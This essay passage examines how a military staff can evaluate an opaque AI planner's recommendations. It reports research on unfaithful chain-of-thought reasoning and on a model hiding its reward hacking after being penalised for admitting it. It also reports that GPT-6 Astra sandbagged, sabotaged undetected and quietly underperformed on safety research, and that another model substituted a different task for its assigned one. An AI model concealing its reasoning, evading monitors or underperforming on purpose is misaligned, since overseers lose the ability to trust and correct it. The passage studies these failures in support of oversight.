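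Other reasons are too long to follow. A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought. If the AI strategist produced 200,000 words of it, an officer reading 250 words a minute would need more than 13 hours to read it. He could ask another AI to read it, but that might make things worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in records of another's behaviour. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the difference. Plausible reasoning in the chain of thought may have led the reviewing model to accept actions it would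 otherwise have flagged.

The hardest reasons to recover are those that no human concept expresses. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is not in words, because the model passes some calculations repeatedly through the same block of its network without writing any text in between. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. An unwritten calculation may still have a simple meaning that a specialist could work out, such as "the bridges are late", but some calculations may have no equivalent in human concepts.

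### Testing whether written reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the choice. An unfaithful explanation can still be convincing. Suppose the AI strategist wrote that the corps should wait for its bridging equipment, and the equipment was in fact late. The staff would have a good reason to wait, but they would not know whether it was the system's reason.

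Researchers usually cannot look up a model's true reasons, so they give it one they can test for. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a staff should not take a long explanation as a sign of openness. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models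 learned to follow the hints but hardly ever mentioned them, and often made up arguments for the wrong answers.

Later models differ widely in how often they acknowledge a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

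Young found that models acknowledged only about 54 per cent of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with the user. If the staff's request reveals that the commander would like to wait, the system might recommend waiting for that reason and never mention it. Young also found, by counting keywords, that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. An army that saved only the system's final explanation would lose the part more likely to mention what influenced the recommendation.

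*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues about what somebody wanted. All 15 were less likely to write that they were following a preference if it came from a software tool instead of the user, or if the cue only implied it. An AI strategist would get most of its information from databases and sensor feeds, which are the kind of source the models disclosed less often.

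The hint test may make models look less faithful than they are. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. Similarly, an officer who plans around rain has used the weather report even if he never cites it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were classed as faithful by other measures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that 348 of 690 pieces of model reasoning did not disclose an outside cue, but it does not treat that proportion as a rate of hidden reasoning, because it describes only what the text contains. Scoring is also uncertain. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

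An AI's chain of thought can be useful even when it doesn't faithfully show how the AI reached its decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can expose far more misbehaviour than looking at actions and answers alone. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn that after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents' chains of thought were one of the few ways investigators could find out what had happened. Historians similarly use a general's memoirs without trusting everything in them.

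### How rewarding good reasons can spoil them

Training the system to give better reasons may not improve its plans. Suppose reviewers read a model's explanations during training and reward the ones that look sensible. The model can earn the reward by basing its plans on better reasons or by writing better reasons for the same plans. The reviewers see only the text, so they reward both equally, and changing the text may be easier.

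Suppose that 30 of every 100 plans rest on a bad reason, such as copying an old plan that does not fit, and that the written reasoning reveals this in 24 of them. The other 76 plans look sound, but 6 of them, or 8 per cent, rest on a bad reason. After training, 25 plans rest on a bad reason, but the written reasoning reveals this in only 3. Now 97 plans look sound, and 22 of them, or 23 per cent, rest on a bad reason. Training has improved the plans slightly, but a plan that looks sound is now almost three times as likely to rest on a bad reason.

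In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that was cheating on programming tasks. At first it often wrote in its chain of thought that it meant to cheat. When they penalised such admissions, it kept cheating but often no longer wrote about it.

Even if nobody judges a model's explanations, training may not make them more faithful. Rewarding only correct answers does not directly encourage a model to describe accurately how it found them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research in which such training made explanations 10 to 14 percentage points less faithful without making the answers less accurate. Chen's group, by contrast, found that it made explanations somewhat more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. The effect evidently depends on the model and the training.

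Developers could reward something other than a good appearance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes rewarding a chain of thought for how much information it gives about the model's own answer. The method was tried on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. *CRoS* (2026) tests another reward. In one number puzzle, all seven models abandoned the correct answer, 1, for a hinted answer of 0. The model trained with the new reward did so too, but it first worked out the correct answer and then wrote that the hint suggested a different one. Its choice was no better, but a reviewer could see what was wrong with it. This would help at the river, where an officer who read that the system had copied its 36 hours from an old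 plan could reject that figure.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models were poor at changing what they wrote in their reasoning when asked to, which suggested that they would also be poor at hiding things there. By September the company had a model, GPT-6 Astra, with more control over what it wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra stated that it was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it was harder to catch misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating there.

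When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without OpenAI's internal monitors catching it. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from tests of this kind, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, a longer technical report, which says Astra was also harder to monitor on OpenAI's standard tests, some of which did not push the model to hide anything.

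A later example comes from ordinary use. According to an OpenAI report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), Astra quietly did poor work on some safety research, and in most of those sessions its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do so.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. It found that several ordinary ways of improving a model increase one ability or the other. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by their chains of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has no model to sell, reached a similar view from its own testing. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill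 and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

None of this proves that Astra would misreport its reasons for a military plan. The tests measure whether a reader can catch a model doing something forbidden, and a system that waits 36 hours for a poor reason has broken no rule. Still, an army that relied on reading the chain of thought could find that the next version's reasoning revealed less. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, a large group of researchers from several companies and institutes, had warned of this a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called readable reasoning a promising but possibly fragile means of oversight and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

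### Teaching a chess program's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have recovered some of a program's unstated reasons. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. It represents each position as a long list of numbers. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in those numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. Each pattern might correspond to an idea the program was using.

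The researchers then discarded most of the candidate patterns. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which suggested that it was useful and teachable. They also compared AlphaZero's games with games between humans and kept only patterns that seemed more typical of the program.

Four leading grandmasters tested the remaining ideas. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves at the end than at the beginning. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, and four players is a very small sample, though few people in the world could have taken part.

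The experiment is evidence against the claim that nobody can ever know the reasons for an opaque plan, because research may explain some plans that are opaque today. But it recovered AlphaZero's reasons only partly. The grandmasters learned to choose more of AlphaZero's moves, which a person can do without being able to explain why the moves are good.

The work was also much easier for chess than it would be for a military campaign. The rules of chess never change, both players see the whole board, and AlphaZero could generate as many games as the researchers needed. A team could look for similar patterns in thousands of simulated river crossings, but it would be studying a simulated enemy. If the simulation's designers had assumed that defenders never move their guns, the team might discover an idea that works only under that assumption.

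### What the staff can check without the system's reasons

The claim that judging a decision requires its reasons is ambiguous, because a reason can be either what produced the choice or a fact that supports it, whoever notices that fact. A pupil who copies the right answer from his neighbour has a bad reason of the first kind, but anyone can still prove that the answer is right. To judge whether a 36-hour wait is a good idea, people need facts that support or oppose it. They need to know what produced the figure only if they want to judge the planner, as the court did when it asked what Rendulic honestly believed about the situation in Finnmark.

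The six requirements for a good decision show how much this leaves for the staff to do. The table applies when the headquarters saves its request, the reports it gives the system, and a list of the options the system compared, with the system's estimates for each.

| Requirement | What the staff can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Whether the request described the right problem | Whether the system worked on that problem |
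| Alternatives | Which options are on the list | Any options missing from the list, and why the system rejected them |
| Information | The age and source of every report | Which reports affected the plan |
| Values | The aims in the request, and the trade-off that the estimates imply | How much weight the system gave to each aim |
| Reasoning | Whether the staff can build their own case for the plan | The steps that produced it |
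| Commitment | Whether the corps has the orders and supplies to carry it out | Nothing |

These checks can expose many bad plans. If the request failed to mention that a neighbouring corps needs the enemy held in place by Wednesday, the problem was framed wrongly, however well the system answered. If the options range from 12 to 60 hours but all use the same crossing site, a reviewer can see that something is missing without knowing the system's reasons. At Minab, a wrong database entry was enough to discredit the choice of target, whether a person or a machine had recommended it.

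A commander can infer something about the system's values from the estimates. If the list predicts 400 casualties after a 12-hour wait and 250 after a 36-hour one, and the system recommends the longer wait, it has in effect accepted 24 more hours of delay to avoid 150 casualties. A commander who believes the delay would cause 300 casualties in the neighbouring corps can reject that trade-off without knowing how the system arrived at it. This works only if the listed estimates determined the recommendation.

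The frame is easy to get wrong because a model may replace the task it was given without saying so. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the written reasoning of several models that had failed to stick to their task. The reasoning of one, a version of Claude, looked responsible, but the model had substituted a safety evaluation for its assigned task. Nobody could have noticed this without the original instructions. An inquiry should therefore read the staff's request before the system's account of how it answered.

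If the staff find their own good reasons to wait 36 hours, those reasons can stand in for the system's missing ones, and the staff can approve the plan regardless of its source. If they find none, the plan may be bad, or it may rest on something they missed. The better the system is, the more often its best plans will be ones the staff could not have justified themselves. An army that approved only plans its officers could justify would be safer, but it would lose much of the system's benefit.

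### Trusting the method instead of the reasons

Some philosophers would let the commander rely on the system anyway. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, a view called reliabilism. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing there is a tree outside the window even if he has no idea how vision works.

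Juan Durán and Nico Formanek extended the idea to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), under the name computational reliabilism. They argued that scientists may be justified in trusting a simulation that nobody can follow step by step, if there is good evidence that it is reliable. They listed four sources of such evidence:

- checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches the real world
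- tests of whether its results survive small changes in the assumptions
- its history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use it.

Durán and Karin Jongsma later made a similar case for medical AI.

This would give the commander at the river grounds to approve the plan before the crossing, without knowing its reasons or its result. The argument from opacity therefore fails. But results still matter, because the evidence that the system is reliable comes largely from how its earlier plans turned out. And since a plan is not true or false in the way a belief is, someone has to decide which earlier plans were sound, and counting victories does not settle that.

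The record must also cover everything that matters to the commander. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on psychological research that distinguishes trust in someone's performance from trust in their morals. A targeting system might reliably find enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them without taking account of nearby civilians, and its record would still look excellent if the testers counted only vehicles.

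A further objection is that nobody can say how reliable a method is without first saying what the method is, and every decision belongs to many methods at once. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Goldman recognised it himself, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued in 1998 that reliabilists had found no principled way to solve it. Suppose that umpires have judged the AI strategist's plans in 400 exercises:

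| Description of the method | Plans judged sound | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The system planning anything | 340 of 400 | 85% |
| The system planning a river crossing | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| The system planning a crossing in flood season against dug-in guns | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| The system planning this crossing today | not yet known | 0% or 100% |

The vendor will quote the first line, which describes the method too broadly because it includes hundreds of easier problems. The third line is closest to what the commander faces, but its five cases are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The last line describes the method so narrowly that it covers only this plan. The method then counts as reliable if the plan was sound and unreliable if it was not, so the record provides no evidence about its reliability in advance.

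The generality problem looks less serious to a commander than to a philosopher, since a commander needs only a useful description of the method, not the one correct description. The 120 river crossings are probably his best choice, because they resemble his problem and are numerous enough to put the true rate between about 61 and 78 per cent. He should then lower his estimate if he has reason to think that floods and dug-in guns make the system perform worse. Officers may disagree about how much to lower it, but they could test their answers.

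War adds two difficulties that Goldman's tree did not have. A software update may turn the system into a different method with no track record. An enemy who notices that the corps always waits for its bridging equipment will start to attack during the wait, so a method becomes less reliable the more often an army uses it.

### Were human commanders ever transparent?

Defenders of AI planning can fairly point out that generals do not always know their own reasons either. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes Clausewitz's *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to quickly recognise a truth that others would see only after long reflection, if at all. Wood and Rebera believe that good practical judgment responds to features of a situation that no rule book could list, and they offer this as a reason to keep people in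 charge of opaque systems. But if they are right, some of the best human decisions also come from a process that nobody can write down.

People misreport their reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. The study was very similar to the hint test, and the shoppers did worse than any of the models.

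But asking a person about a decision can also reveal facts about the situation he faced. The psychologist Gary Klein, in *Sources of Power* (1998), tells of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and moments later the floor they had been standing on collapsed. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein questioned him closely and learned that the room had been too hot for such a small fire, the fire had been strangely quiet, and the water had not had the usual effect. The main fire was directly beneath them, in a basement the lieutenant had not known about, and the floor had muffled its noise.

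He may remember the story as neater than it was, but other people could check much of what he told Klein. The house did have a basement, the rest of the crew had felt the heat, and any firefighter can learn to be wary of a hot, quiet room. The questioning turned up facts that supported the decision, even if nobody can be certain that he made it because of them.

The officers at the river could question their system in the same way, and should check any facts it offers, but they would lack several things that help with a human witness. The lieutenant remembered being in the building, while a model questioned in a new session usually has only the saved text. Colleagues who have watched a general for twenty years can tell an inquiry whether his explanation sounds like him, and he can lose his command or go to prison if he lies. His questioners also know from their own lives how fear, tiredness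 and vanity affect judgment, so they know where to probe. A language model's mistakes may come from causes that no human would think to ask about, and its developers may have trained it to give explanations that people like.

These advantages vary, since nobody can question a dead general, and Sadat kept his early planning from the council that might have challenged it. Machines also have an advantage, because engineers can remove one report from the input and run the machine again, which nobody can do with a general. Klein and Daniel Kahneman agreed in 2009 that intuition deserves trust only where events follow regular patterns and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters often work in such conditions, but hardly anyone commands a corps across enough defended rivers to develop reliable intuition about crossing them. An army should therefore be almost as wary of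 a general who feels that 36 hours is right as of a machine that cannot explain the same figure.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want armed forces to adopt "narrative audits", which would turn a commander's reasoning into a record that others can hold him to. They fear that officers who habitually defer to AI will never develop their own judgment. At the river, the commander could write down before the crossing why he accepted the 36-hour wait, what he had checked and what would have made him refuse. His account would not explain the AI's plan, but an inquiry could question him about what he wrote. The army would have to avoid promoting officers for well-written audits, or officers would learn to write better reasons for the same decisions, as the models did in training.

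## Testing an unexplained plan from the outside

A commander who records why he accepted the 36-hour wait needs to cite more than his trust in the system. He cannot find out the system's reasons, but his staff can read the plan, give the system altered versions of the problem, and compare its forecasts with what happens.

### Asking officers to grade the plan

The simplest test is to show the plan to experienced officers and ask how good it is. Most of the six requirements for a good decision concern how someone reached it, so officers who see only the plan cannot apply them, but they can notice when the plan contradicts itself.

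*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on military problems, including one based on a battle in an African capital, where rebels had occupied a building beside a maternity hospital during a dust storm. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed scaring the rebels off the roof with a fake radio warning of a helicopter attack, although its plan had already noted that the storm kept helicopters on the ground. The plan also called for protecting the hospital, but it called for snipers to shoot at the fuel cans on rebel vehicles and mentioned one such vehicle in the courtyard next to the hospital. An officer could reject the plan for these contradictions without knowing anything about the model.

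Plans without such obvious mistakes are harder to grade. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) compared the work of human staffs with the output of CADET, a US Army planning program built on rules written by people. CADET takes a commander's outline of an attack and works out up to 500 detailed actions, with their timings, routes and expected losses. It does less than an AI strategist would, because the commander has already chosen the course of action. It is also less opaque, because users can watch it build the plan a few steps at a time. Users typically did this only a few times, and let the program run to the end once they trusted it.

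The experiment used five attacks from past army exercises, each by a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers. Each attack had one plan written by a human staff and one produced by CADET and lightly edited by a retired officer. The experimenters then made a second copy of every plan in the opposite style, tidying the human plans to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent terms to CADET's. Nine officers each graded four plans from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had produced them, and none saw two plans for the same attack. A grade of 5 meant typical quality for the army at the time.

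The average grades for the four kinds of plan ranged from 3.9 to 5.0. Overall, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of human work, compared with about 16 hours for a staff. Kott and colleagues conclude that the program saved this time without loss of quality.

The grades are too scattered to support that conclusion firmly. Their standard deviations ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, so an officer's grade was typically about two points away from the average. Nine officers each graded four plans, which gives only 36 grades, about 18 for CADET's plans and 18 for the human ones. With so few, CADET's plans could have been anywhere from about 1.5 points worse than the human ones to 1.1 points better. Measuring the difference to within half a point would take roughly 120 grades for each kind of plan.

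A plan's appearance may also have affected its grade. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original form and, to judge from the other averages, about 5 after the experimenters had tidied them up without changing the content. This gap could also be due to chance, but it is much larger than the one between CADET and the humans. Some officers strongly disliked CADET's long, detailed tables and marked the plan down for them because they wrongly assumed that a staff had wasted time making them.

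So one colonel's opinion of the 36-hour wait would be worth little. A headquarters would need many officers to grade the plan separately, mixed with human plans in the same format. Even then, they could miss a fault that shows only across many plans, such as the system waiting 36 hours at every river. When the developers of CADET interviewed military planners, some worried that its plans would be predictable to an enemy.

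### The trial at Nellis

The difference between people and software was much bigger in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. War on the Rocks reports that an AI system produced courses of action in less than a minute, and that 97 per cent of them were rated viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action got that rating.

The 97 per cent came from one supplier's tool. Before the tool received the problem, the supplier had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a standard form and translated the written material. In a real headquarters, much of the work is discovering, for example, that two spreadsheets give different figures for a unit's fuel. The comparison is fair only if the human planners received the same prepared data. The trial lasted just two weeks. One operator called the tool's output an "80 percent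 solution", and experienced people still had to find the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of its options unworkable.

Before relying on such figures, an army should find out who gave the ratings, whether the raters knew which plans were the machine's, and whether they worked for anyone with an interest in the result. The CADET experimenters took care to hide the source of each plan because officers might favour or dislike computers.

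The rating also covered only viability, meaning whether a plan could work with the fuel, forces and other resources available. Waits of 12, 36 and 60 hours at the river might all be viable, even if two of them were bad choices. A high score would reassure the commander that the corps could carry out the plan, but it would not help him choose among the three.

### When the planner is better than the graders

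Expert grading becomes less reliable if the system plans better than the experts do. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play that move at about one in 10,000. Strong players watching the game first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and players came to admire the move.

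The victory alone does not prove that move 37 was good, any more than a successful crossing would prove that the corps was right to wait. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after replying badly to Lee's unexpected move 78. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, the program's estimated chance of winning was still about 70 per cent after that mistake and did not fall until around move 87. A strange move by a very strong program may therefore be brilliant or wrong, and the people watching may not be able to tell which. Go players can now check such moves with stronger programs, but armies have no equivalent way to check a plan for a river crossing.

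How much an officer's objection should count depends on how good the system is. Suppose that officers reject 80 per cent of unsound plans but also 30 per cent of sound ones, because they do not see how those plans would work. If 90 of a system's 100 plans are sound, the officers reject 8 unsound plans and 27 sound ones, so a rejected plan is still probably sound. If only 50 are sound, officers with the same error rates reject 40 unsound plans and 15 sound ones, so the commander should usually listen to them.

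Letting them veto plans may be worthwhile even with the better system. It would reduce the share of unsound plans among those the army carries out from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, but they would also veto 27 good plans. An army that could not survive a failed crossing might accept that loss.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to test a system without a judge who is better than the system. The tester asks related questions whose right answers must satisfy a known rule, even if nobody knows those answers. For example, Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup cannot be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage. If the system's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the test does not show which.

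They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win, so the score should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the score changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. In another test, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

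These failures are rare, so a person who tried a few dozen positions would probably find none. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many serious failures when they used a program to search for positions likely to cause them. Making Leela examine eight times as many possible continuations reduced the failures but did not remove them.

Language models did much worse. When GPT-4 separately estimated the chances that an event would and would not happen, the two figures added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent in 10.9 per cent of cases. It failed a harder check, based on Bayes' rule, 58.8 per cent of the time. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was asked to decide whether defendants should get bail, in 78 out of 1,560 cases it refused bail to someone but would have granted it to the same person with a worse criminal record.

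These results are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often a current system would fail. The more lasting question is whether consistent answers are also more accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) studied this with ten kinds of check. They measured an inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning the same election, and will bet at those odds, a gambler can charge it 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the first party wins, and another 60 cents for the same bet on the second. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

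Paleka and colleagues then compared these measurements with how accurate the same models' forecasts turned out to be. The most useful checks involved conditional probabilities, the chance of one event if another occurs. On questions from prediction markets, failing one such check had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting badly, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On questions drawn from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The simple check on an event and its opposite was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited range of models, and they acknowledge that better models tend to do better on both the checks and the forecasts, which accounts for part of the correlation.

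### Consistency checks at the river

The staff could check whether the system's probabilities for the crossing are consistent with one another. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance that the last bridging company arrives on time, and an 80 per cent chance that the corps gets across if it does. The chance of both must then be 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent. If a separate query for that combined chance returns 75 per cent, at least one of the three figures is wrong. The staff could find this mistake without knowing the true odds or why the system chose 36 hours.

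They could also mirror the map, putting the enemy's guns on the left instead of the right, and see whether the system still recommends 36 hours. This test is less clear-cut than in chess. The staff would also have to mirror the roads, the current and the wind, and the sun would still rise in the east, so it might dazzle one side's gunners instead of the other's. Changing the villages' names is a cleaner test, since a name cannot affect a crossing.

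The staff should compare the system's estimates as well as its recommendations, because a changed recommendation is not always a serious failure. If the system gives the corps a 62 per cent chance of success if it waits 36 hours and 61 per cent if it waits 12, a trivial change could reverse the recommendation, and the commander would lose almost nothing by following either answer. It would be far more worrying if changing the village names reduced the estimate for the 36-hour wait from 62 per cent to 35.

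Testers should submit the original request several times before changing anything. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth did this with five language models and an imaginary crisis over Taiwan. They collected 20 answers at a time and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms usually produces a score of about 0.08, and they counted 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. Every model gave inconsistent advice by this standard, and some pairs of recommendations had almost nothing in common.

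Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random. Shrivastava and colleagues also turned that setting down to zero and found that, for most of the models, rewording the request without changing its meaning could cause even more inconsistency than the randomness did. The models are now old, and two different plans may both be good, as two competent staffs might disagree. But if the same request produces waits of 12, 36 and 60 hours on three attempts, the commander has no reason to treat 36 as carefully calculated.

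Failing a consistency check is much stronger evidence against a system than passing one is evidence for it. A system that recommends 36 hours at every river will pass the mirror test, and a forecaster who gives every event a 50 per cent chance will pass several of the checks that Paleka and colleagues used. They also built a program that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks it targeted, but they did not reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. An army should therefore keep some of its checks secret from the supplier, who might otherwise train the system to pass them.

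### Changing or removing what the system knows

The staff can also change facts that should affect the plan. They might tell the system that enemy guns can reach the waiting reserve. If it still recommends 36 hours and predicts the same number of casualties, it has probably ignored the guns.

Removing reports one at a time can show which ones the plan depends on. If deleting the report about the bridging company cuts the recommended wait from 36 hours to 12, that report evidently made a difference. The staff would then know something about the system's reasons, but not how it got from the report to the figure or whether the report justified so long a wait.

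This method can miss a report that matters. If two reports both mention the bridging company, deleting either one may change nothing because the system still has the other. The staff would have to delete both at once, and they may not know which reports to group. With 20 reports there are 190 pairs to try and more than a million combinations. A fast system might test them all, but nobody in the headquarters would have time to study the results.

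Li and colleagues studied the effect of missing information on a larger scale. They wrote 136 problems based on conflicts since 1945 and gave them to nine language models in January and February 2026. They scored each plan from 0 to 1, then removed some of the information and tested the models again. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine, scored 0.84 with all the information, 0.82 with 20 per cent of it missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing.

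False information did more damage, lowering the same model's score to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 per cent of the facts. The models tended to choose one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the other. When facts were missing, they often relied on a simple remaining measure, such as the number of troops on each side, instead of planning more cautiously or requesting more information.

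At the river, the staff could test for this by giving the system one report that the last bridging company will arrive at hour 35 and another that it will arrive at hour 60. A careful planner would point out the conflict or choose a plan that works in both cases. This matters because an enemy can create such conflicts deliberately. War on the Rocks warns that an opponent could mislead a headquarters with decoy units and false signals, without touching its software.

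### Who decides what a good plan is

The scores from these 136 problems depend on what three experts in military law, who wrote the checklists, considered a good plan. For tactics, a plan can earn up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for assigning forces, two for timing and two for protecting the army's own troops. A plan that got its timing completely wrong could therefore still earn eight of the ten points, a score of 0.8. That would be misleading for the river plan, where timing is the main question.

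Three language models, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then applied the checklists. They were also among the nine models under test, and finished second, first and fourth respectively. The judges may have given higher scores to plans like their own. The design cannot rule this out, though Li and colleagues may simply have chosen good models as judges.

As a safeguard, they compared several models' verdicts with those of human experts on 27 of the problems. The models agreed with the experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 per cent without them. The detailed results concern whether a plan broke the law of war, so they give weaker support to the scores on tactics. An expert who can tell that a plan unlawfully endangers a hospital may be no better than others at judging how long a corps should wait.

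Removing information also makes plans harder to score fairly. If the checklist stays the same, a model can lose points for overlooking a hospital that nobody told it about, which would mean judging its decision by facts it did not have. The best plan on 40 per cent of the information may also differ from the best plan on all of it. A fairer test would have officers plan with the same gaps and compare their plans with the models'. Without that comparison, a fall from 0.84 to 0.52 shows that the model needs good information, but not that a human staff would do better.

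### Comparing what people and the system expected

After the crossing, the staff can check the system's forecasts against what happened. Friedman and Zeckhauser credit Sadat with relative foresight, which they measure by comparing a decision-maker's forecasts with those of others who had similar information. The comparison matters because some things are much easier to predict than others. A weather forecaster in the Atacama Desert, where it hardly ever rains, will nearly always be more accurate than one on Mount Washington, which has some of the world's most unpredictable weather. It is fairer to compare each with colleagues in the same place.

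The calculation starts with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 20 per cent chance of rain scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, if it rains and 0.04 if it stays dry. Friedman and Zeckhauser then work out how many standard deviations a leader's score is from the average score of everyone who made a forecast.

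They apply this to President Barack Obama's 2011 decision to send special forces to a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he was there at 95 per cent, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60. Other estimates were around 70 or 80, and a team assigned to be sceptical said about 40. These five figures average 69 per cent, but Obama said the chance was fifty-fifty.

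Bin Laden was there, so Obama's Brier score was 0.25, which was 0.74 standard deviations worse than the average of 0.15 for all six estimates. The raid is one of his most famous successes, but it counts slightly against his foresight. He could still have been right to order it, because with so much to gain, a 50 per cent chance might have been enough.

In December 2009 Obama announced the Afghan Surge, which would send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. His military advisers were confident that this would help, while he questioned their assumptions through months of meetings. The Surge recaptured territory but did not create the conditions for containing the Taliban, so his doubts count in favour of his foresight even though the policy failed. A critic could still ask why he approved a plan he doubted.

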